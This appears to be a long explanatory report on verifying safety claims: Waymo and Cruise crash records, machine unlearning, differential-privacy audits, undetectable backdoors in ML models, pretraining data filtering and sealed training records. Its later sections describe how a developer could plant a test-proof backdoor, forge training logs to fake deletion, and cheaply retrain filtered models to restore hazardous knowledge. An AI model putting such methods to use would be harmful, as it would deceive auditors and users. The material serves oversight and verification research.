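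Simulation and closed-course tests let engineers stage dangerous situations instead of waiting for them. Waymo compares its software's collision avoidance with a model of a driver who is unimpaired and already looking at the hazard. It also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. Waymo says the software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results bear more directly on deaths than a count of minor collisions does. But human crashes include only the situations that human drivers get into, and a driverless car may make mistakes that no person would.

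UL 4600, a voluntary standard first published in 2020 by the American safety organisation Underwriters Laboratories, sets out what a safety case for an autonomous vehicle should cover. The developer has to address a long list of hazards and common oversights and have an independent assessor review the safety case, but the standard doesn't prescribe a particular road test or a maximum crash rate. It also calls for "safety performance indicators", which are measurements that would reveal a false claim once the vehicle is in use. For example, a developer that claims its cars stop for school buses might count how often they fail to.

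Waymo uses its own safety framework and safety case to decide whether to release each version of its software. The aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk", which is a qualitative judgement. The company treats its crash record after release as a check on that judgement.

Expanding in stages limits the damage if the judgement is wrong. Companies begin in a few neighbourhoods and add cities, hours and types of road as the cars perform well. Over its first million miles with no one at the wheel, Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind that drivers report to the police. That was encouraging evidence about ordinary crashes but very weak evidence about deaths. A fleet ten times as deadly as human drivers would still have about a 90% chance of covering a million miles without killing anyone.

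The main argument for going ahead anyway is that people also die in crashes during the wait. *RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model for weighing small early risks against larger gains later, since cars that drive more may improve sooner. The argument is reasonable if the cars do improve and start out about as safe as human drivers. It is weaker on fairness, because the pedestrians who bear the early risk have not agreed to it and may not benefit.

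### The record by 2026

Waymo has compared its crash record with that of human drivers several times as its mileage has grown, including in two peer-reviewed studies. *Comparison of Waymo RO Crash Data to Human Benchmarks at 7.1M Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported crashes per mile, according to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026). *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles and split the crashes into eleven types. It found 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, as eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out* reports. At Waymo's current benchmark rate, human drivers would have had about 12 such crashes over the same distance, so an 85% reduction means Waymo had about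 two. So few crashes are compatible with a true reduction anywhere from about 40% to 98%.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, the San Francisco Bay Area, Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the percentage reductions and the number of crashes avoided that Waymo publishes. The intervals account for random variation in Waymo's counts but treat the human rate as exact.

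| Type of crash | Expected from average human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | about 437 | about 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Results for single cities can mislead. In Atlanta, Waymo had no serious crashes, which it lists as a 100% reduction. Human drivers would have had about two on average over the same 8.6 million miles, but about 15% of the time they would have had none just by chance.

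The size of the reduction also depends on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo uses police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. Its benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Waymo's San Francisco rate of 0.67 is 90% below the San Francisco benchmark but only 66% below the Phoenix one.

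Waymo also adjusts the injury-crash rate for human drivers upward, because the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator, estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to the police. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for airbag deployments or serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer than they are.

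Mismatched units can cause a larger error. A human crash involves 1.8 vehicles on average, so researchers have to count crashed vehicles for both human drivers and Waymo. If they count crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for Waymo, Waymo looks nearly twice as dangerous relative to human drivers as it is.

The average driver may be a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or driving old cars. Nobody records how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for them. However, Waymo describes a study of insurance claims that also compares its cars with newer cars driven by people. Over 25 million miles, the study found 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for drivers of cars from model years 2018 to 2021.

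Waymo's own researchers did much of this work, but federal rules require the company to report its crashes, and it publishes its mileage and case lists so that others can repeat the calculations. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. This method cannot measure crash rates, but the paper concludes that the results of the two approaches agree in direction.

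The evidence now supports the claim that Waymo's cars have far fewer injury, airbag and serious-injury crashes per mile than average human drivers on surface streets in these five areas. None of the adjustments above comes close to removing the difference. The claim does not extend to freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, to snow, which these cities rarely get, or to other companies' cars.

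### From minor crashes to deaths

The early case for deployment assumed that cars with fewer minor crashes would also cause fewer deaths. Waymo's record partly supports this assumption. The 80% reduction in injury crashes over the first 7.1 million miles was close to the 82% reduction over 271 million, and serious-injury crashes have fallen by even more. Police-reported crashes had fallen by only 55% over the same early miles, so they were a poorer guide to the later reduction in injury crashes. The most minor collisions are probably even less informative. In 41% of the collisions Waymo reports, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, both vehicles' speeds changed by less than 1 mph.

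Among human drivers, a small number of very dangerous trips can raise the number of deaths even when crashes fall overall. In 2020 Americans drove less and had about a fifth fewer police-reported crashes, but more of them died on the road. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* attributes the higher death rate to a minority who sped, drove impaired or went without seat belts.

Waymo argues that its software does not speed, drink or look at a phone, and that its cars require passengers to wear seat belts. This is a good reason to expect fewer deaths from those causes. But the reduction is 96% for injury crashes between vehicles at intersections and 48% for rear-end injury crashes, so the overall effect on deaths depends on which types of crash kill people and whether the cars introduce new types.

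There is still too little direct evidence on deaths to compare Waymo's cars with human drivers. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles, though that rate is not adjusted for the streets where Waymo drives. Waymo says it has too few miles to detect a significant difference, so it does not report deaths separately. If its cars cause half as many deaths per mile as human drivers, a test with 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference would need roughly 1.1 billion miles. Waymo now drives more than four million miles a week and would reach that total in about four years at that pace.

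By the time the cars have driven enough miles to show whether they are safe, they will be running different software. Waymo pools the miles from all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. The pooled crash rate therefore describes past versions better than the current one, and a new release can introduce a fault that doesn't show up in it.

### Cruise in San Francisco

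On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the car over, as Cruise had designed it to do after such a collision. The woman was underneath, and the car dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

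Pulling over is usually sensible after a minor collision, but a human driver would probably have known that someone was under the car, or got out to look. A library of human crashes would not contain this kind of mistake.

Cruise then gave regulators an incomplete account. California's Department of Motor Vehicles said that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. A law firm hired by Cruise later found that employees had tried to play the full video in meetings, sometimes over a poor connection, but had not mentioned the dragging. Cruise's written reports to NHTSA also left it out. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise soon halted its driverless service nationwide. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a $1.5 million penalty and admitted in a separate criminal settlement to submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business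 that December.

Checking safety after deployment depends on evidence that the operator usually holds. Cruise had the video and the vehicle's logs, and it chose what to show the regulator. The episode is also a reason to assess each company's technology and safety record separately. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) found that Cruise's driverless cars had crashed more often per mile in San Francisco than Waymo's, although Cruise's figures covered only about 750,000 miles.

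### Waymo and the school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus flashing its red lights, because children may be crossing. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. On 20 August 2025, the company released software that changed how the cars predict what other road users will do. After that, according to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), some cars stopped for a school bus, calculated that they might be in its way, and drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

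The release had reached most of the fleet by mid-September, and Waymo dates the first known case to 22 September. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October in response to media reports, according to its notice, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and decided in December to file a formal recall. It counted 12 related citations and no collisions. Michigan Public (2025) reports that the Austin school district described one case in which a car passed the bus while a student was still in the road.

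The district had asked Waymo to stop driving at school pick-up and drop-off times. In an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an NHTSA official asked whether the company had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025). Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo declined to suspend service because it believed the software fix was sufficient.

The district lent Waymo seven buses and a parking lot for a four-hour test, but then recorded two or three more violations. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a bus in Austin and prompted a remote worker to say whether it was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that federal investigators found that six vehicles, including the Waymo, had passed the bus during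 that stop. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the district had documented 23 violations by late January.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the recall had worked, because most of the violations came after the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

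None of these violations would appear in Waymo's crash statistics, because nobody was hit. The cars could have an excellent injury record and still do something that, repeated often enough, will eventually kill a child. Engineers could have checked for this behavior directly, as with Boeing's assumption about pilots. They could have run each new release past a parked school bus many times, with and without children. The four-hour test suggests that even a direct check has to cover more situations than engineers can set up in one parking lot.

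### When deferral is defensible

Limiting how much a fleet drives limits the harm it can do while evidence about its safety is collected. A fleet twice as deadly as human drivers would cause about 0.2 deaths in its first ten million miles. At Waymo's current four million miles a week, it would cause between four and five a year. Exposure also has to be limited for each software release, because one fault can reach thousands of cars at once. Waymo spread the August release over several weeks, but most cars already had the new software when the first violation it knows of occurred.

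Operators can also restrict when and where their cars drive after finding a problem. In 2026 Waymo recalled software that might let its cars drive into standing water on faster roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a remedy, and it restricted freeway driving after finding that its cars might enter closed construction zones there.

A federal order requires companies to report crashes, including minor ones, which gets the evidence to someone other than the operator. Developers can also seal records for later inspection, but a crash report is most useful while the cars are still running and a regulator can act on it. When a Waymo car hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026, causing minor injuries, the company told NHTSA the same day. Waymo said that the car had braked from 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that its model estimated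 an attentive driver would have hit her at 14 mph. But the model assumes the same approach speed, so it doesn't show whether an attentive driver would have approached more slowly. NHTSA is also asking how the cars should behave around a school at drop-off time.

The order covers crashes, so it would not have revealed the school-bus violations, which cameras on the buses caught. Reporting rules should therefore also cover dangerous behaviour that does not cause a collision. The Cruise case also gives regulators good reason to demand the full video and logs instead of a company's summary.

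Finally, someone must be able and willing to stop the cars. California took 22 days to suspend Cruise, and the suspension immediately ended the risk there. In Austin, the school district could only ask Waymo to pause service during school hours. Waymo refused, and its cars kept passing stopped buses after the company said it had fixed the fault.

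## Deleted data, privacy and backdoors: properties that depend on how a model was trained

Suppose that a woman uploads photographs to an app, and the company behind it trains a face-recognition model on them. Later she asks the company to delete all her data, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation and similar laws allow. Deleting the files is quick, but removing their influence from the model is harder, because it may have memorised some of what the photographs contained, and each of its millions of weights depends on many people's pictures. The company tells her that it has removed her data from the model, and she has to decide whether to believe it. Her question is about what happened during training, so it won't become clearer as more people use the model, whereas driverless cars produce evidence about their safety as they drive.

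Researchers call this kind of removal machine unlearning. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) defines it by comparing two cases. In one, the company trains on all the data and then unlearns the woman's photographs. In the other, it never had them. Unlearning succeeds if both cases produce the same distribution of models. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance. For example, the program shuffles the data, so two runs on the same photographs usually end with different weights.

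Testing the model can sometimes refute the company's claim. If a chatbot still recites a home address that appeared only in the deleted records, the company has not removed it. A chatbot that doesn't recite the address in testing might still do so when given a different prompt.

### What the weights cannot show

A regulator with access to the weights might hope to do better. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, argue that the weights cannot settle the matter either. A training program changes the weights in many small steps. At each step it takes a batch of b examples, works out how the error on each one depends on the weights (the example's gradient), and moves the weights against the average gradient:

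w_new = w_old − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) / b

Here g₁ to g_b are the gradients, and η sets the size of the step. The update depends only on the average gradient, and different batches can have the same average, just as 3 and 7 have the same mean as 4 and 6. A company that wants to keep its model can therefore look for a batch without the woman's photographs that would have changed the weights in almost the same way. If it finds one for every step that used her photographs, the same weights could have come from training with or without her data.

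A detailed training log doesn't solve the problem by itself. One kind of log saves the weights at intervals and lists the batches used in between, so that a verifier can rerun some of the steps and compare the results. But the company has the genuine log, and can forge another by replacing only the batches that contain her photographs. Thudi and colleagues tried this on a small network that reads handwritten digits. They drew random batches of 1,000 images, kept whichever came closest to reproducing the original step, and matched the weights to within about a millionth of a unit on their distance measure. Large batches are easier to imitate because the averages of large random samples are close together.

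They conclude that deletion can be clearly defined only in terms of the procedure used. A company can claim that it followed a particular unlearning method, but it must then let outsiders check that it did.

Later researchers have disputed how practical the forgery is. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (2024) finds that current methods don't match the original gradients closely enough, so a verifier can easily detect them. Dixit (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, proves under mild assumptions that suitable substitute data are vanishingly rare, so false claims of deletion can in principle be detected. Thudi and colleagues had already acknowledged that their attack might not defeat every verification scheme. These results help a regulator who has the full log, but they are of little use to one who has only the final weights, because the comparison needs the intermediate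 weights and the claimed batches. A more precise comparison also doesn't help when two people have uploaded the same picture, because both copies produce the same gradients.

Another response is to choose a property that outsiders can test. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) accepts that definitions based on a retrained model generally can't be audited, and proposes a statistical test on the model's outputs instead. The woman probably cares about what strangers can learn about her, and this test may be closer to that. But it tests what the model reveals now, and does not show that the company trained a model without her photographs.

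### Retraining in shards

The most convincing way to remove a person's data from a model is to retrain it from scratch without that data, but retraining a large model for every request is far too expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues reduce the cost with a method called SISA (sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated) training.

The company first divides its data into shards that share no records and trains a separate model on each shard. To answer a query, it combines the models' answers, for example by majority vote. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves the weights before each new slice. When the woman asks for deletion, the company finds the shard that contains her photographs, restores the last weights saved before they were added, and retrains from there without them. With 20 shards, one request requires retraining on at most 5% of the data.

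Bourtoule and colleagues tested the method with 20 shards of 50 slices each.

| Task | Deletion requests | Speed-up over full retraining | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping records (Purchase) | 8 | 4.63 times | under 2 percentage points |
| House numbers in photographs (SVHN) | 18 | 2.45 times | under 2 percentage points |
| Everyday objects in photographs (ImageNet) | 39 | 1.36 times | 19.45 percentage points |

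Accuracy falls because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data, which matters most for complex tasks. Starting from a model already trained on other data reduces the accuracy loss on those tasks to about two points, but then someone has to know that the other data did not include the woman's photographs. The company also has to store the saved weights. The savings from sharding disappear once there are about three requests for every shard. If 60 requests arrive together and fall at random among 20 shards, the company will have to retrain about 19 of them.

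With SISA, an auditor can examine the saved weights and the list of which records went into which shard, and could repeat the retraining of one shard with modest computation. The linking assumption is that the list is true and complete. Bourtoule and colleagues assume an honest company. A dishonest one could keep a second copy of the photographs in another shard, and an honest one might do the same by accident if a friend had uploaded the same pictures. Cryptographic records of training are meant to remove the need to trust the company. *zkUnlearner* (2025) proposes one with defences against forged batches.

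### Ordering a company to destroy its model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has sometimes avoided the problem by ordering companies to destroy the whole model. In 2021 it settled a case against Everalbum, a photo-storage company that had promised to delete the pictures of people who closed their accounts but had kept them. The company had also used customers' photographs to develop face recognition. The order required it to delete the pictures, the facial data derived from them, and any models or algorithms developed with them. In 2022 the FTC imposed a similar requirement on WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, whose Kurbo app had collected children's data without their parents' permission. In 2023 Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain that had used face recognition to look for shoplifters, also agreed to such a requirement.

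Destroying a model removes the need to check what it learned, and takes away the benefit the company gained from breaking the rules. But a regulator can't easily confirm that no copy survives, and in the Everalbum case the FTC relied on a written statement under penalty of perjury. Destruction is reasonable when a company should never have had most of the data, but hard to justify when one person out of a hundred million withdraws consent.

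### Differential privacy

A company can also limit in advance how much any one record influences the model. Differential privacy is the standard way to define such a limit. A training algorithm A is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible models,

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Under differential privacy, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any outcome by a factor of at most e^ε, plus a small allowance δ. An ε of 0.1 limits the factor to about 1.1, while an ε of 8 allows nearly 3,000. The usual method caps the size of each example's gradient during training, then adds random noise to the total to hide any single example's contribution.

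The definition compares the probabilities of different outcomes, so it describes an algorithm, not a single model. For example, an algorithm that ignores its data and always outputs 7 is perfectly private, with ε equal to zero. Another algorithm outputs 7 if the woman's record is in the data and 8 if it isn't. Its output reveals whether she took part, and no value of ε, however large, satisfies the definition with a small δ. Someone who sees only a 7 cannot tell which algorithm produced it. Similarly, a regulator who receives only a trained model cannot determine the ε of the algorithm that trained it. Thudi and colleagues compare this to deletion, where the guarantee must also come from the procedure.

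Differential privacy is not the same as deletion. Bourtoule and colleagues point out that it keeps each record's influence small but not zero, because a model that no record influenced would have learned nothing. The guarantee also applies to one record at a time. If the woman has 20 photographs in the data and δ is zero, the guarantee for all of them together has 20ε in place of ε. An ε of 0.5 therefore limits the factor to 1.6 for one photograph, but allows a factor of about 22,000 for all 20.

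### Why an audit gives only a lower bound

Although nobody can measure ε from a single model, an auditor who can run the training algorithm many times can test a claim about it. The auditor trains some models with a particular record and some without it, and then tries to guess from each model whether the record was there. This is a membership test. For example, the auditor might guess "yes" whenever the model's error on that record is unusually low. Differential privacy limits how well any such test can do:

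(TPR − δ) / FPR ≤ e^ε, so ε ≥ ln[(TPR − δ) / FPR]

The true positive rate (TPR) is how often the test flags a record as present when it was in the training data, and the false positive rate (FPR) is how often the test flags a record that was not. If a test has a TPR of 10% and an FPR of 1%, and δ is zero, the ratio of TPR to FPR is 10, so ε must be at least ln 10, or about 2.3. A company's promise that ε is 1 would then be false.

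If the company had promised an ε of 3, the audit wouldn't show that the promise is true. A better test might catch 30% of cases with the same false alarm rate, which would raise the lower bound to 3.4, above the promised 3. The guarantee covers every possible test, record and dataset, and the auditor has tried only one of each, so establishing an upper bound requires a mathematical proof.

The number of models trained also limits what an audit can show. Suppose an auditor trains 1,000 models without the record, and a perfect test raises no false alarms. By the 3/T rule from aircraft software, the false positive rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000. The audit can then establish at most that ε is above ln(1/0.003), or about 5.8, so it could not refute a claimed ε of 8 with 95% confidence, however badly the algorithm leaked.

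### A published guarantee that was false

In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a new training method called backpropagation clipping. Its developers had published their code and claimed an ε of 0.21 with a δ of 10⁻⁵. They also reported results about 30 times better than the previous state of the art, which may have been a reason for suspicion.

Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and another 100,000 on the same set plus one image, which they had deliberately mislabelled and marked with a checkerboard pattern in the corner. Their test classified a model as trained on the extra image if its error on that image fell below a threshold, which they had chosen using other models. The test correctly identified 4,922 of the models trained on the image and wrongly flagged 174 of the others.

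An ε of 0.21 allows a ratio of up to about 1.2 between the two rates, but the observed ratio was 28. Even after a very generous allowance for chance, the ratio was at least 16, which puts ε above 2.79. If the claim had been true, the probability of such a result would have been less than one in ten billion.

The cause was a coding error. The program had to add enough noise to hide the influence of any one example, but it divided that influence by the batch size, which the calculation had already accounted for. With batches of 4,096 images, it added only 1/4,096 of the noise it needed. The method's developers accepted the finding and began to correct the code. Tramèr and colleagues knew of two similar mistakes in other programs.

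The privacy guarantee failed because the code ran a different algorithm from the one in the proof. An audit is a good way to find such faults, and it need not take much computation. Tramèr and colleagues calculate that training 1,000 models, which takes about eight hours on one graphics processor, would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence. They recommend audits even for methods with a correct proof.

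Similar faults can hide in software libraries that many companies share. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) describes a continuing gap between the privacy such software promises and what it delivers. The paper notes that testing only inputs and outputs works poorly on long chains of components, and proposes an audit that also looks inside the program to find where the guarantee breaks.

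### Backdoors that nobody can detect

In the audit above, both sides were honest. A customer who buys a model from a dishonest developer is in a worse position. Suppose a bank hires an outside company to train a model that approves or refuses loans. The bank can measure the model's accuracy on applications it kept out of the training data. But the company may have planted a backdoor, a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key turn a refusal into an approval by changing a few details of the application.

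Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved two theorems about this situation in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. The first shows that if secure digital signatures exist, a dishonest developer can give any classifier (a model that sorts inputs into categories) a backdoor that no one can find by testing. Without the key, the bank could not feasibly find a single input on which the original and altered models differ, even if it could query both. The altered model is therefore just as accurate as the original.

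The second theorem is stronger but covers only two simple kinds of model. Even an investigator who has the training data and the complete model, including its weights, has no efficient way to tell whether the model contains a backdoor. One kind of model uses a technique called random Fourier features, and its proof assumes that a problem called continuous learning with errors is hard to solve. The other is a network with one hidden layer, and its proof assumes that a problem called sparse principal component analysis is hard to solve. These assumptions are unproven, but disproving them would require solving problems that researchers have long believed to be hard, including some that underlie modern cryptography.

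The theorems establish that a clean scan cannot, in general, rule out a backdoor. A scan catches practically none of the backdoors they describe, so a bank that thought there was a 5% chance of such a backdoor before the scan should still think so afterwards. The theorems do not show that every backdoor is undetectable, and investigators do find cruder ones. The second theorem also does not cover large language models.

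The result also affects whether we can check a model's robustness to small changes in its input. Goldwasser and colleagues show that a backdoored model can look identical to a robust one even though every input can be changed slightly to alter the model's answer. They call this a significant obstacle to certifying robustness.

If inspection fails, the bank can ask for evidence about how the model was trained. That evidence would have to cover the data, the program and the random numbers used in training. Goldwasser and colleagues note that a verifier would need to supply those numbers or confirm that they were properly random. This might work when the bank specifies the algorithm and only rents computing power. It is much harder when the bank hires the company for its expertise and does not know what the right procedure would be.

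### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) later proved, in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, that in some cases a user can remove a backdoor without knowing whether the model has one. They compare this to washing hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

The idea goes back to the 1980s. Suppose a calculator gives wrong answers to a random 15% of sums, and nobody knows which ones. To add 17 and 25, the user can pick a random number, add it to the first number, subtract it from the second, and add the two results. The calculator gets all three steps right about 61% of the time. If the user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most common answer, it will almost certainly be correct. This works even if the calculator gets 17 + 25 wrong, because the user doesn't have to rely on its answer to that sum.

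This works for addition because the answers to different sums are related in a known way. The theorems for models similarly require the correct answers to lie close to a linear or polynomial formula, or to one of a class of functions that includes shallow decision trees. This is an assumption about the world, and the proofs show that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The theorems make no assumption about the suspect model that the user cannot check.

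It is uncertain whether the method will help with realistic models. If loan defaults followed a simple formula, the bank might not need an outside company to train its model, and no one has a comparable formula for recognising faces or answering questions in English. The researchers call their results preliminary. Still, with this method the bank would not have to attempt an impossible inspection, and it can use trusted data to test whether a formula roughly fits.

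### Keeping hazardous knowledge out of a model

Training history also matters when a developer claims that a model cannot help someone make a biological weapon. This claim is about what the model can do, and the training history can be evidence for it. Wrong answers on a test are weak evidence that the model lacks the knowledge, and the case is stronger if the model was never trained on the relevant documents.

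Developers can try to remove the knowledge after training, or they can filter the documents out before training. They also call the first approach unlearning, although here the aim is to remove an ability rather than the traces of one person's record. The difference between the two approaches matters most for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download and train further.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared the two approaches. The researchers trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters (weights), on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments). They trained one model on all the data. For others, they first flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list of biological keywords. The strictest filter removed every flagged document, about 8% of the main training data and 9% of the data for a shorter final stage.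 A gentler version used a small model to identify which flagged documents in the final stage were really about hazardous topics, and removed about 5% of that stage's data. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

They measured the result with a public set of multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge without being dangerous themselves. The questions were easy to game, since always choosing the longest answer scored 46%. The researchers removed those that other models could answer from the choices alone, and also tested the models without showing them the choices. Without the choices, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

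The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models further on hazardous-topic papers. In earlier studies, a few hundred steps of further training had usually undone safeguards added after the original training. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as long as the best post-training safeguards tested. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text weakened those safeguards but had no effect on the filtered models.

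The filtered models could still use information given in the prompt, and they answered well when the researchers included a paper's abstract with the question. Adding a safeguard after training blocked this, but no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both trained the model further and supplied the text.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* that one training run of the kind O'Brien and colleagues used costs about $50 in rented computing, if the attacker has the skill and a suitable set of documents. An attack is therefore still cheap even if this resistance makes it take ten times as much effort.

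They also ran their own experiment with models that learn from protein sequences instead of text, training models of five sizes with and without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at predicting features of viral proteins, especially the larger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. But further training on the missing proteins restored the main ability they tested. For the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, this cost between $47 and $79. The cost rose with model size, which suggests that filtering may protect larger models better, but all the models were small compared with frontier models.

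Developers may be able to do more during training than leave documents out. O'Brien and colleagues tried adding deliberately false biology texts and found no convincing benefit. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, had more success by repeatedly adjusting the model during training to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text, using medical knowledge as the example. An attacker needed more than 20 times as much further training as with filtering alone to bring a model of 1 billion parameters up to an ordinary model's performance on medical papers. If the same factor applied to the models in *Deep Ignorance*, the attack would cost about $1,000 instead of $50, which might deter a casual user but would not stop a determined group.

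A filter can also remove too much or too little. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, point out that unwanted passages often appear in otherwise harmless documents, so removing whole documents loses useful text. They filter individual tokens instead. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes the leading AI developers, warns that the same biological knowledge helps people design vaccines and modify pathogens, and that a model may work out dangerous facts by combining harmless ones. It reports that small datasets may be enough to reverse unlearning, and that developers rely more on post-deployment measures, which they can implement and assess more reliably.

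The linking assumption for filtering is therefore that the model cannot work out the missing knowledge and that nobody will supply it later. This is easier to defend when the developer keeps the weights private, because it can then monitor what users submit and control further training. O'Brien and colleagues see an advantage in the models' ability to use supplied text, because a developer could give trusted users access to a database of sensitive papers and withhold it from everyone else.

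Outsiders also have to believe that the filtering took place. O'Brien and colleagues found that several frontier developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they judged the result. A regulator checking such a claim faces the same difficulty as the woman with her photographs, because the weights don't show which documents the developer used. If the claim turns out to be false for an open-weight model, the developer can't take the model out of service, as California did with Cruise's cars, because it can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

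## Training records sealed now and checked later

An inspector can't tell from the weights what a developer filtered out, so the proof has to come from training records. A dishonest developer could rewrite those before anyone asked for them. In one form of deferred verification, the developer makes a cryptographic commitment to the contents of its records during training, keeps them secret, and later opens parts of them for an inspector. The commitment makes any later change to the records detectable.

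### Sealing the records

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters called a hash. The same file always produces the same hash, but changing one comma produces a completely different one. With a secure function, nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same hash, or to work backwards from the hash to the file. People can still test guesses, so it is wise to add a random number to anything short before hashing it.

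Publishing a hash commits the developer to a file without revealing it. For example, a developer could publish the hash of its list of training documents in March. In September, an inspector asks for the list, computes its hash and compares it with the published one. If they match, the list is the one the developer hashed in March. But the developer could have hashed a false list, so the inspector also needs a way to test whether the list is true.

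*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls this problem "proof of training data". In the paper's scheme, the developer keeps the data, the training code and settings, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training. Developers of large models already save checkpoints. The developer can hash these files and hand over only the hashes.

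Later, the inspector randomly picks some segments of the run, each stretching from one checkpoint to the next. For each segment, the developer reveals the two checkpoints and the data used between them. The inspector confirms that these files match their hashes, then repeats the training from the first checkpoint to see whether it arrives at the second.

Few developers would hand their weights and data to a regulator, let alone to a foreign government. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) suggests a "trusted cluster", a small set of computers that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The developer opens its files only there, and only the result of the check leaves.

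### How many segments to check

Repeating the whole run would cost as much as the original. As Choi and colleagues point out, a government that did this routinely would spend as much on computing for its audits as every AI developer combined. Sampling is far cheaper. If a share f of the segments is false and the inspector checks n of them at random, the chance of picking at least one false segment is

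1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With 1% of segments false and 300 checks, this is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%.

| Share of segments that are false | Chance that 300 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | over 99.9% | 29 |
| 1% | 95% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 26% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 3% | about 30,000 |

The number of segments the inspector has to check depends on the share that are false and hardly at all on how many segments the run has. Checking 300 segments covers 10% of a run with 3,000 segments but only 1% of a run with 30,000. Saving more checkpoints therefore reduces the work of the audit, but each checkpoint may take up terabytes, and the developer has to store them until the inspector comes.

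The inspector must choose the segments after the developer has sealed the record, or the developer could prepare honest ones for inspection. The calculation also assumes that a rerun always exposes a false segment. If reruns expose false segments only half the time, the chance of catching the developer with 300 checks falls from 95% to 78%.

Sampling works well against a developer that cheated throughout the run, but poorly against one that needed to cheat only once. If a developer put forbidden documents into one of 10,000 segments, checking 300 segments at random would miss it 97% of the time.

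### Why an honest rerun doesn't match exactly

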